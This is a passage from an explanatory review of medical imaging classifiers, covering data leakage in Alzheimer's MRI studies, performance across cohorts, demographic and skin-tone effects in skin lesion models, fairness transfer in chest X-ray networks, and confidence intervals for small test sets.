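Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, reviewed 32 studies that trained such networks on MRI scans. Six clearly had data leakage, and the descriptions of ten others were too vague to rule it out. Splitting by slice was one cause. Some researchers also made altered copies of images before dividing the data, so versions of one image could end up in both the training and test sets. Others chose their settings using the test set, or may have started from a network already trained on people in the test set.

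In the studies where Wen and colleagues detected no leakage, classifiers distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with 76% to 91% accuracy. Several of the other studies reported 98% or more. One of these had a published accuracy of 99%, but two other groups who ran its released code each got 82%.

*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 44 studies, found much the same pattern. The 27 studies with a confirmed split by patient and no other major warning signs reported accuracies of 66% to 90%, while those at high risk of leakage reported 95% to 99%. The studies also differ in their tasks and data, so leakage may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Among the reviewed studies, the share at high risk fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the first figure is based on only three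 studies.

The practice continues. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), a systematic review, found that about 31% of studies used slices or small patches of scans, and that researchers who fed these to convolutional networks seldom reported splitting their data by patient. *Progression-Aware and Explainable CNN–Transformer Framework for Multiclass Alzheimer's Disease Staging Using MRI* (2026) still calls the assumption that slices are independent "established practice".

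### From ADNI to AIBL and OASIS

Wen and colleagues also trained their own models on ADNI and tested them on all three cohorts. They set aside 100 patients and 100 healthy people from ADNI for testing, and didn't use any of the test sets until peer review had ended. The table gives balanced accuracy for models trained on each person's first scans. The hippocampus is a brain structure involved in memory, and Alzheimer's damages it early. The last model, a support vector machine (SVM), is an older method that separates the two groups using a weighted sum of grey matter density at each point in the brain.

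| Model | ADNI validation | ADNI test | AIBL | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, whole brain in 3D | 82% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| Network, region around the hippocampus | 88% | 89% | 84% | 69% |
| Networks, 36 separate blocks of the brain | 81% | 81% | 81% | 64% |
| Network, slices, split by patient | 79% | 76% | 76% | 65% |
| Network, slices, split by slice | 100% | 75% | 80% | 68% |
| SVM | 88% | 88% | 88% | 70% |

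The network with the leaky split scored 100% in validation and 75% on new people from the same cohort. Yet it did about as well as the network with the correct split on all three test sets. So the leak inflated the validation score without making the model noticeably worse, and a test on new people was enough to reveal it.

Most of the models performed nearly as well on AIBL as on ADNI, even though AIBL has almost six healthy people per patient and ADNI has about one. A change in class balance alone doesn't affect balanced accuracy, so it can't explain the much lower scores on OASIS. Wen and colleagues suggest that those scores are due to OASIS's less rigorous diagnosis, which relies on the CDR alone and gives an Alzheimer's label to some people whom ADNI would place in the MCI group.

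Calling the OASIS diagnoses "less rigorous" may be unfair. Marcus and colleagues report that examination of brain tissue confirmed Alzheimer's in 93% of people diagnosed with these methods, including at the earliest stage. The OASIS diagnoses could be mostly right, and the disease less advanced than in the ADNI patients. In Wen's test, 72% of the OASIS patients had very mild dementia, compared with 48% of the ADNI patients. Some OASIS patients scored 30 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a test of memory and thinking, while no ADNI patient scored above 27.

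The difference in CDR grades would matter most for a model that detects every patient with mild or worse dementia and none with very mild dementia. Raising the share of very mild cases from 48% to 72% would lower that model's sensitivity by 24 points and its balanced accuracy by 12. The SVM's balanced accuracy fell by 18 points, so the difference in grades can't explain the whole drop. Patients of the same grade may also have been less ill in OASIS, or the healthy people there may have been harder to recognise.

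A year earlier, Samper-González and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Wen's, had concluded the opposite, that their SVM generalised well. Its balanced accuracy was 87% in ADNI and 76% in OASIS, and they compared it with an SVM trained on OASIS itself, which reached only 70%. When they drew 70 patients and 70 healthy people from each cohort, models trained and tested within one cohort scored 85% in ADNI, 86% in AIBL and 67% in OASIS. The model trained on the smaller ADNI sample also scored 67% on OASIS.

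This is good evidence that the OASIS participants are harder to classify, whichever cohort the model comes from. A locally trained model serves the same purpose here as the radiologists in the Stanford chest X-ray comparison. The OASIS scanner's weaker magnet probably explains little, because within ADNI the SVM scored 85% on scans from magnets of that strength and 88% on scans from stronger ones.

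### Training with six healthy people per patient

Samper-González and colleagues also tested whether uneven classes in the training data matter. For AIBL, they randomly dropped 370 of the 442 healthy people, leaving 72 in each class with similar ages and test scores. The SVM's balanced accuracy rose from 79% to 85% when it used grey matter density at every point in the brain, but stayed at 86% when it used averages over 120 brain regions. In ADNI, where the larger class was at most twice the size of the smaller, balancing made little difference.

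They conclude that balanced groups may help when the imbalance is very strong and the model has a very large number of inputs. The gain in AIBL doesn't prove that the balanced model ranked patients better, because a lower threshold might have produced the same six-point gain without discarding anyone. The gain is also about the same size as the standard deviation across random splits of the AIBL data, which was six points.

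### How age and severity change the AUC

Marcus and colleagues note that healthy brains start to shrink in early adulthood and shrink faster in old age. People with Alzheimer's have smaller brains than others of their age, with particular loss around the hippocampus. A network can therefore use general shrinkage as a sign of disease, but how well that works depends on the ages of the people it compares.

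Suppose a network's score simply measures shrinkage, and that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where d is the difference between the average scores of patients and healthy people, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If Alzheimer's adds 1 to the score and each year of age adds 0.05, the results are as follows.

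| Healthy people compared with patients | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years younger | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| The same age | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 10 years older | 0.5 | 0.64 |

The formula does not include prevalence. All three rows use the same network and disease, and they differ only in the choice of healthy people.

Disease severity affects the AUC in a similar way. If very mild dementia adds 0.5 to the score and anything worse adds 1.5, the AUCs against healthy people of the same age are 0.64 and 0.86. A cohort's AUC is the average of these, weighted by the share of patients at each stage. It would be 0.75 in ADNI, where 48% of patients have very mild dementia, and 0.70 in Wen's OASIS sample, where 72% do, even if both cohorts had equal numbers of patients and healthy people.

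The age gap in the full OASIS cohort is larger than any in the table. Its healthy participants are 45 years old on average and its patients 77. Of the 316 healthy people, 218 (69%) are under 60, but none of the patients are. A rule that uses only whether someone is under 60 therefore has an AUC of (1 + 0.69) / 2 = 0.84 for telling patients from healthy people, by the same formula as the hospital-only rule in the pneumonia data. The networks in the August 2026 comparison could have used age in this way as well as memorising individuals, and splitting by patient would not have prevented them from using age.

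Restricting the cohort to older people removes most of this advantage. *TriFuse-AD*, a benchmark built on OASIS, includes only the 198 participants aged 60 or over and splits them by patient. The task is to distinguish between no dementia, very mild dementia and more advanced disease. No network that used MRI alone beat an ordinary model using tabular data. That model's F1 score averaged 0.474 over the three classes, compared with about 0.3 for random guessing.

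Age may also explain another of Wen's results, though the evidence is thin. Four of the models were used to predict which people with MCI would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Their balanced accuracy was 69% to 75% on the ADNI test set but only 52% to 64% in AIBL. Wen and colleagues point out that the AIBL participants were older, by about four years on average. But there were only 33 of them, so chance alone could move the result by about 15 points in either direction.

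Reporting results separately for each age group would be a more direct check. Few researchers seem to do this. Of the 44 studies that Young and colleagues reviewed, 35 did not control for confounders such as age, and only seven included any external validation.

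## Skin lesion classifiers tested on other ages, sexes and skin tones

Researchers who have separate results for each age group can work out how much of a fall in accuracy comes only from a different mix of ages. Suppose a skin cancer classifier is right for 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones. If 70% of a cohort is young, the classifier's accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.905. If only 30% is young, its accuracy is 0.845. As with class balance, the fall of 6 percentage points is the change in shares (40 points) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the groups (15 points).

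### Reweighting to a common mix

To compare two cohorts, researchers can apply the same group shares to both, as was done with class shares in the brain tumour comparison. Suppose the second cohort had given accuracies of 0.93 for younger and 0.74 for older patients. Its overall accuracy would be 0.797, almost 11 points below the first cohort's. With the first cohort's 70:30 mix, the same two accuracies would give 0.873. The difference in age mix therefore accounts for 7.6 points of the fall, and lower accuracy within the age groups accounts for the other 3.2.

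Accuracy within an age group still depends on the proportion of its lesions that are cancers, so reweighting sensitivity and specificity separately is safer. However, this requires dividing the lesions into smaller groups. PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection, has 1,179 usable lesions. Dividing them by five age groups, two sexes and two diagnoses leaves 17 benign lesions from men over 80, so one error changes that group's specificity by about six percentage points.

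Reweighting can't make up for a group missing from the test set, because there is no accuracy to weight. A group with very few cancers is nearly as bad. Researchers usually record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (very light skin that always burns) to type VI (deeply pigmented skin that never burns). *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of a Stanford collection in which the 25 images of types III and IV include one cancer. Sensitivity in that group can only be 0% or 100%, and the 95% confidence interval for a perfect score would run from 2.5% to 100%. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) mentions validation data with a single type VI case. Giving type VI a weight of 10% would let that patient move the overall accuracy by ten percentage points.

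The same method works for the mix of diseases. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google classifier on patients from Stanford's clinics. They resampled each dataset to match the other's mix of conditions. The classifier counts as correct if the right condition is among its first three suggestions. The Stanford figures below are for photographs taken by clinicians.

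| Mix of conditions | Accuracy on development data | Accuracy at Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| As in the development data | 82.6% | 83.6% |
| As at Stanford | 78.9% | 73.6% |

The original nine-point fall, from 82.6% to 73.6%, disappears with the development mix of conditions, but 5.3 points remain with the Stanford mix. Unless sampling error explains this difference, the classifier did worse at Stanford mainly on conditions that are more common there, such as infections. Rikhye and colleagues emphasise the first comparison, which makes the mix of conditions look like the whole explanation.

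They also found no association between errors and age, sex or skin type. The skin type result is weak evidence because only 63 patients had type V or VI.

### Choosing the mix of patients before training

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, controlled the mix of patients in the training data. They used images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. After removing duplicates and repeated images of the same patients, they had 35,884 lesions, 7,074 of them malignant. They then used linear programming to select the largest training sets that met exact quotas.

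Raumanns and colleagues used seven training sets with 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 100% women. These sets were the same size, with equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions and of patients above and below 60. Three more sets varied age. In the "younger" set, 35% of patients were 50 or under and 5% were over 80. The "older" set reversed those shares, and the third had 20% in each of five age brackets. They tested every network on held-out images with an even mix of patients.

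They trained a ResNet-50 on each set in three ways:

- The baseline network predicts only whether a lesion is malignant.
- The "reinforcing" network also predicts the patient's sex or age, which is supposed to make its internal features more general.
- The adversarial network has a second part that tries to work out sex or age from those features, and training penalises the features when it succeeds.

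Five repetitions of each combination gave 150 networks. In the sex experiments, overall internal AUCs were between about 0.79 and 0.85, and no strategy was clearly best. When men were the majority in training, all three strategies did better for men. The baseline network did better for women only when it was trained on women alone, and a training set with 95% women gave no such advantage. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that the networks use cues specific to men, such as body hair. Adversarial training reduced the sex gap when most patients were women, but it often still did better for men in other mixes.

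The reinforcing strategy failed on male-majority data because the sex predictor classified practically everyone as male, which gave the rest of the network little information about sex. When 95% of the training patients were men, the predictor's Brier score (the mean squared error of its probabilities) was 0.96 for women, where 1 is the worst possible. Giving everyone a 95% chance of being male would have scored 0.90.

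The results for age were different. The youngest bracket had the highest AUC and the oldest had the lowest, whichever ages dominated the training set. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and pigment changes hide the signs of cancer in older skin. The width of the brackets may also contribute, because the youngest covers ages 0 to 50 and the next three cover ten years each. Within the youngest bracket, the cancers cluster near 50 and the benign lesions are spread over all ages. Age itself can then raise the AUC, as in the dementia scans, because a network that recognises young skin can rank many benign lesions correctly without using any features of the lesions. Consistent with this, the correlation between the reinforcing network's age predictions and true age was between 0.35 and 0.71 in the youngest bracket and about 0.1 or less in the others.

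For age, the effect of the training mix is harder to judge, because the "older" set had only 2,348 training images, compared with 4,740 in the "younger" set.

### The same networks in Brazil and Italy

Raumanns and colleagues ran their unchanged networks on PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian dataset of smartphone photographs, and AUCs were notably lower than on the ISIC images. Cancers make up 71% of the lesions in PAD-UFES-20 and half of the internal test set, but this difference in class balance can't lower an AUC.

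Results were still best for the youngest patients. In the other four age brackets, AUCs were similar whichever age mix the network had trained on. The sex mix of the training data also had less effect than before. Adversarial networks trained mostly on women did better for women than for men, unlike on the ISIC images.

On DERM7PT, an Italian collection of 1,011 dermatoscope images, AUCs fell less and results for men and women were more similar. That suggests the camera caused much of the problem with the Brazilian images. The Brazilian lesions may also have been harder to classify, because Raumanns and colleagues kept only those with a biopsy result, and doctors seldom biopsy a mole that looks harmless. The researchers ran no significance tests, so the smaller differences between groups could be noise.

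An earlier study of a commercially approved classifier, trained on more than 150,000 images, found no significant sex difference even though most of the training patients were men. Raumanns and colleagues think their own much smaller training sets may have made the networks more sensitive to the mix of men and women in them.

### One hundred images of dark skin

Neither experiment provides much evidence about skin tone. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) trained networks to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermatoscope images from Austria and Australia that shows mostly light skin. One network used all 6,998 training images, of which 774 were melanomas. A second used the same 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions. In the table, "skewed" and "balanced" describe the mix of diagnoses, not skin tone, which was skewed towards light skin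 in both training sets.

The third network, CAMEO, used the balanced images plus copies in which software kept the lesion but repainted the skin around it in a synthetic tone, from very light to very dark. This was meant to stop the network from using the surrounding skin as a shortcut.

For the external test, Attia and Mukherjee collected 100 ISIC images of dark skin. Half of them show melanoma, as in the internal test set. The counts in the last two columns come from their published percentages.

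| Network | Internal test, 342 images | Dark skin, 100 images | 63 images judged similar to the training data | The other 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 74.3% | 82% | 54 correct | 28 correct |
| Balanced | 84.8% | 64% | 51 correct | 13 correct |
| CAMEO | 83.6% | 66% | 50 correct | 16 correct |

The balanced network's accuracy fell by almost 21 points, while that of the skewed network, which was lower internally, rose by nearly eight. Attia and Mukherjee suggest that the skewed network's larger training set happened to cover a wider range of images. This is plausible, because balancing the classes meant discarding 5,450 images. However, each result comes from one trained network, and an accuracy measured on 100 images is uncertain by eight or nine points in either direction.

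Attia and Mukherjee attribute most of the balanced network's fall in performance to images unlike anything in its training data. To identify these, they measured how well the main patterns in the training images could reproduce each new image's internal features. They set the cut-off so that 95% of HAM10000 validation images would pass. Of the dark-skin images, 63 passed, and the balanced network classified 81% of those correctly. They argue that a model cannot fairly be penalised for failing on the rest.

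The skewed network's results undermine that argument. It was trained on the same collection and classified 28 of the 37 excluded images correctly, so they were not impossible to classify. The filter also labels an image foreign when its features, as computed by the balanced network, are unusual. Because that is the network being tested, removing such images is likely to inflate its measured performance.

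Even on the 63 similar images, performance recovered less fully than the accuracy suggests. The balanced network's AUC on these images was 0.80, compared with 0.91 internally, and CAMEO's fell from 0.91 to 0.68. The class balance of the 63 images is not published. As many as 50 could belong to one class, and a classifier that always chose that class would then be 79% accurate.

A filter like this could still be useful in a clinic if it rejected unfamiliar images and the clinic sent those patients to a doctor. But it would reject 37% of the dark-skin images and only 7% of the internal test images. A hospital would need to know both figures and the accuracy on the remaining images.

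Repainting the background made the network more stable on artificial images. Over five training runs, changing the background of the test images lowered CAMEO's accuracy by 2.1 points on average, compared with 8.2 for the balanced network. On photographs of real dark skin, CAMEO got only two more images right. The repainted images show lesions as they looked on light skin, which may be why they were a poor substitute for photographs of dark-skinned patients. Random backgrounds that didn't imitate skin tones worked just as well in the artificial test, and Attia and Mukherjee accept that the skin tones were not essential.

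They also tried to sort the internal test images by skin tone automatically, using the colour of the skin around the lesion. They gave up because shadows or hair had darkened many of the images classed as "dark". Reweighting by skin tone therefore still requires someone to record each patient's skin tone.

### Diverse Dermatology Images

The best-known benchmark for skin tone is the Diverse Dermatology Images collection (DDI), which contains images of lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses from Stanford's clinics. For lesions in patients with Fitzpatrick types V and VI, Daneshjou and colleagues looked for a lesion with the same diagnosis, photographed within the same three-year period, in a type I or II patient of the same sex and similar age. This matching removes much of the difference in patient mix between the two groups, so the results need less reweighting.

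The 2021 version has 440 images, including 208 of light skin, 49 of which show cancer, and 207 of dark skin, 48 of which show cancer. Daneshjou and colleagues tested three classifiers on it: ModelDerm, which is available online; DeepDerm, which follows a well-known 2017 design; and a third trained on HAM10000. The table gives their AUCs.

| Classifier | Original test set | DDI, all | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin | DDI, light skin, common diseases |
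|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

All three classifiers scored 9 to 15 points lower on dark skin than on light skin. On light skin, they scored 20 to 30 points lower than in their original tests, and the loss was still at least 17 points when uncommon diseases were excluded. Skin tone therefore accounts for the smaller part of the fall. Much of the rest may come from the choice of lesions, since every benign lesion in DDI had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy. The HAM10000 classifier was also trained on dermatoscope images but tested on ordinary clinical photographs.

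At the original thresholds, ModelDerm detected 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin, while DeepDerm detected 69% and 23%. The HAM10000 classifier's sensitivity fell from 68% on its own test set to 4% on DDI as a whole, although it had the highest AUC of the three.

Daneshjou and colleagues also retrained DeepDerm with three methods meant to equalise performance across groups, but none significantly narrowed the gap. The training data had no skin tone labels, so the team grouped images by source dataset, a rough substitute for skin tone.

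The final version of the study, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), reports that further training on DDI images closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. The retrained classifiers then need external testing on a different dataset. Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases. They often label training images, so their errors can affect classifiers as well as their own diagnoses.

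### What later studies found about skin tone

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, found that the average AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. It also found the lowest AUCs in smartphone settings, which is consistent with the Brazilian results.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, argue that unfamiliar diseases are a bigger problem than skin tone. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to the internal features of each of four networks. With features from a cancer-trained network, balanced accuracy was 0.62 on eight familiar kinds of lesion, but 0.21 on seven broad categories in SCIN, an American collection dominated by conditions such as rashes and infections. On DDI, the gap between the best and worst skin tone groups was 0.14 for that network and 0.10 to 0.18 across all four.

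The disease effect is larger, but by less than the raw figures suggest. DDI's task has two classes, so balanced accuracy ranges only from 0.5 for guessing to 1, and a gap of 0.14 covers 28% of that range. On the same scale, the cancer-trained network loses about 49% when the diseases change.

The skin tone gaps are also very uncertain because each group had only 55 to 77 test images. If about a fifth of those images were cancers, chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 12 points between the best and worst of three groups. The cancer-trained network also did worst on the lightest skin, while another network did worst on the darkest. These results do not establish a consistent skin tone gap, but they don't rule out a large one, since the confidence intervals extend as high as 0.31.

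According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the best algorithm from a 2019 ISIC competition had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on a familiar benchmark but 58.8% on images closer to everyday practice. It did especially poorly on diagnoses absent from its training data.

Newer image collections may allow better tests. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) lists PASSION, from sub-Saharan Africa, and DermaCon-IN, from India. Skin tone is still measured poorly, because the Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight rather than its color. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that researchers have questioned whether the scale measures skin tone validly and repeatably.

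### Whether fairness transfers

Developers can train a network to have similar error rates in different groups, which is one common definition of fairness. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks that are fair in this sense stay fair at other hospitals. They used six training methods to train 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, and tested them on five other collections. For each disease, they compared the share of cases the networks missed in groups defined by age, race, sex, and sex and race together. For the label "no finding", they compared the share of ill patients whom the networks called healthy.

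On test images from the same source as the training data, the share of enlarged hearts that ordinary networks missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several of the methods nearly removed that difference while keeping a similar AUC.

Networks with a higher AUC on data from their training source also tended to have a higher AUC on data from other sources, but fairness was much less predictable. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of finding and patient group. In five, the networks that were fairer on data from the training source tended to be less fair on other data, and in three more the positive correlation was weak. The correlations ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lung across age groups, to −0.50 or lower, for collapsed lung across groups defined by both sex and race.

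A simple sum explains how this can happen:

gap at the new site = gap at the old site + change for group 1 − change for group 2.

One network trained on CheXpert gave falsely reassuring results at almost the same rate for women and men (a gap of −0.1 points). On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. The formula gives a new gap of 3.0 points (−0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8), close to the published 3.2.

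Patient mix alone can produce such a change. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of advanced cancers and 40% of early ones. If half of the cancers in each sex are early, it misses 25% of cancers in both sexes and looks fair. At a clinic where 80% of women's cancers are early but still only half of men's, it misses 34% in women and 25% in men. When Yang and colleagues equalised age, race and disease prevalence in their test set, some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained.

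The paper recommends choosing networks whose internal features reveal the least about a patient's group. On average over 42 combinations of external dataset, finding and patient group, this gave smaller gaps between groups than choosing the network that was fairest on the original data. The published p-values, as low as 10⁻⁹⁴, seem to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples per method. They are little indication of how often the rule would work at another hospital.

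Yang and colleagues acknowledge objections to seeking equal error rates across groups. Equal error rates can conflict with good calibration in each group, and for "no finding", the fairer networks had larger differences in calibration. Enforcing equality can also make results worse for everyone. Sex or age may be a real cause of disease, in which case removing all information about it would discard something medically useful.

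Yang and colleagues tested skin images only internally, where the gaps between age groups and between sexes were under two points, and did not test skin tone. Raumanns and colleagues provide some direct evidence on whether fairness carries over to external images of skin lesions. Adversarial training, which removes information about sex, gave similar results for men and women internally when 95% of the training patients were women, but the same approach favoured women on the Brazilian and Italian images. This agrees with Yang's main finding, but it also means removing demographic information did not reliably keep the networks fair.

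## How often performance falls, and how precisely small cohorts measure it

It takes more than one study to show how often classifiers do worse on outside patients. Systematic reviews are a better guide because they collect every study that meets stated criteria, but their findings depend on those criteria and on which results were published.

### What the reviews found

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 deep-learning algorithms that diagnosed disease from radiology images alone and had an external test. The algorithms came from peer-reviewed studies in PubMed published from January 2015 to 1 April 2021. Seventy algorithms (81%) did worse on the external data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 21.

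If external data made no difference, about half of the algorithms would have done worse by chance, so the fact that 70 of 86 did worse is strong evidence of a general fall. The size of each fall is harder to interpret. Suppose every algorithm had an AUC near 0.85 and truly lost 0.05, and every internal and external test set contained 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients. Sampling error alone would then give the measured losses a standard deviation of about 0.055 around the true 0.05. The table compares that prediction with the review's results, as broken down in AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*.

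| Change on external data | Algorithms in the review | Prediction if all truly lost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 (24%) | 18% |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 (24%) | 32% |
| Fell by less than 0.05 | 28 (33%) | 32% |
| Unchanged, or rose by less than 0.05 | 12 (14%) | 15% |
| Rose by 0.05 or more | 4 (5%) | 4% |

The match is close, although real test sets varied in size and the algorithms can't all have lost the same amount of performance. We can't tell from these counts alone whether nearly all the algorithms had a modest loss or whether some were sound and others badly flawed. Noise of this kind may also explain why Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic, including the size of the development dataset, associated with the size of the fall.

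Yu and colleagues also combined different diseases and performance measures. If some of those measures were plain accuracy, a change in prevalence could account for part of the fall.

*Radiology artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Judge and colleagues, 2022), a review known as RAISE, examined 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019. In the 77 that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. It fell by more than 10% in 17 of them (22%), which is close to Yu's 24%. The two reviews cover overlapping years and probably share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Outlining organs or tumours was the most common task in RAISE, so the 77 may also include programs that do this instead of diagnosing disease.

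The fall was similar in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026), a review of 78 studies of networks that recognise standard views of the fetus on ultrasound. Of these studies, 27 (35%) had an external test. The median fall in accuracy was 0.064 (interquartile range 0.031 to 0.118). This is weak evidence about diagnosis, because naming a view is a different task. The review also included only studies that explained the network's predictions or measured their uncertainty, and 44 of the 78 used the same public dataset or versions of it.

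A classifier can perform much worse on new patients even when the average fall across studies is small. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) narrowed 342 records to six studies of CT or MRI, in which the median fall in AUC was about 0.03. In one of these studies, a detector of neck fractures was tested on an external cohort of older trauma patients. Its sensitivity held (85% internally, 86% externally), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so the rate of false alarms among patients without a fracture rose fivefold, from 6% to 30%.

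A reported external test may not involve a new hospital. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* counted external validation in 40 of 213 studies (19%), but most of these used another public benchmark. Its example is a model trained on the 2020 edition of a competition dataset and tested on the 2021 edition. Successive editions can share patients, so such a test may have the same fault that Asare found in the Bangladeshi brain scans.

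### Models that held up or improved

*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies that used data ranging from voice recordings to brain scans. Only 20 had an external test, and 10 of those reported internal and external results that could be compared. Performance was lower on the external test in eight of the 10 studies and higher in two.

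Four of the 20 used brain imaging alone, and their results were mixed. One model, trained on a large research collection, rose from 96.4% accuracy to 98.2% on MRI scans from a hospital in Jammu, India. Another fell from 96% to 67% on 40 scans from a different dataset. The other two had external figures but no comparable internal ones. One of these had an AUC of 0.957 at another centre with a different scanner. Pinto Neto and Pinho warn that some of the external sets on which models maintained their performance were small, including one of 42 scans and one of 73. Even a perfect score on 42 scans is compatible with a true accuracy of 92%.

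An external set can also be easier than the internal one. The largest gain in Yu's review came on a public breast ultrasound set that contained very straightforward examples, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. Yu and colleagues add that text or markers in the images may act as shortcuts.

*Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes an eye cancer model whose AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 on lesions from the Mayo Clinic. The review suggests the cohorts differed in how many lesions turned malignant, but a different rate can't raise an AUC by itself. The Mayo lesions may also have been easier to classify, or the gain may be partly chance.

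Comparing studies that have external validation with studies that don't is a poor way to detect a fall in performance. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a meta-analysis of networks that detect macular degeneration in retinal photographs, made this comparison. Average sensitivity and specificity were 91% and 94% in nine studies with external validation, and 90% and 91% in five without. The two groups tested different models, and teams with better models may be more willing to test them elsewhere.

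### What selection does to the averages

Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias because so many studies in their review performed well both internally and externally. If half of the studies with substantial falls had never been published, the true share would be 42 of 107 algorithms, or 39%, instead of the 24% in Yu's review. Rafferty and Rajan, who published results for every pairing of their chest X-ray collections, found AUC losses of 0.2 to 0.3, far above the averages in the reviews, though poor labels may explain some of that.

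Higher reported accuracy in small studies than in large ones is a common sign of publication bias. Pinto Neto and Pinho found a weak negative correlation between sample size and accuracy across all types of data (−0.22), but a positive one for brain imaging (+0.18).

Choosing the best of several networks can also exaggerate a fall by making the internal figure too high. Suppose a team tests ten networks on the same 200 images, and each has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 93% by luck. It would appear to lose about three points at the next hospital, even if the patients and images there were no different. Networks tested on the same images tend to make some of the same errors, so the real effect is smaller. Data leakage also inflates the internal figure and can do so by much more, as in the Alzheimer's network that scored 100%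 in validation and 75% on new people.

### The uncertainty of a small cohort

A confidence interval measures how much a result might vary between samples of patients. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires these intervals in applications for approval of AI devices.

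The simplest formula for a proportion works badly in small groups. If a classifier detects 9 of 10 diseased patients, it gives a sensitivity of 0.71 to 1.09, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed proportion, n is the number of patients and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 9 of 10 patients, it runs from about 0.60 to 0.98. For 90 of 100, it runs from 0.83 to 0.94. André and colleagues point out that width typically shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many patients.

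Sensitivity depends only on diseased patients and specificity only on healthy ones, so a large cohort can still measure one of them imprecisely. Each cohort in the table has 1,000 patients, and sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90.

| Diseased patients | 95% interval, sensitivity | 95% interval, specificity | Margin of error, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60–0.98 | 0.88–0.92 | ±9 points |
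| 100 | 0.83–0.94 | 0.88–0.92 | ±3 points |
| 500 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.87–0.92 | ±2 points |

Plain accuracy has a margin of about two points in all three cohorts, even though the classifier might be missing anything from 2% to 40% of cases in the first. Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, so uncertainty about the smaller class makes it less precise. This is consistent with the results of André and colleagues, who tested interval methods on 12 classification tasks and 12 outlining tasks. They found that averages weighting each class equally needed larger samples for reliable intervals than averages weighting each case equally.

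Researchers can add diseased patients to a test set to measure sensitivity more precisely. They then have to recalculate accuracy and PPV for the natural prevalence, as the RARE25 organisers did by resampling.

### Several images of one patient

Ten images of the same tumour contain less information than images of ten tumours, because a classifier that misses one will probably miss others. A standard approximation for the number of independent images that would be equally informative is

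effective number = number of images / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of images per patient and r is the correlation between errors on images of the same patient. With 100 tumour images from ten patients and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 18. If the classifier detects 90 of the 100, the interval for sensitivity widens from 0.83–0.94 to about 0.69–0.97.

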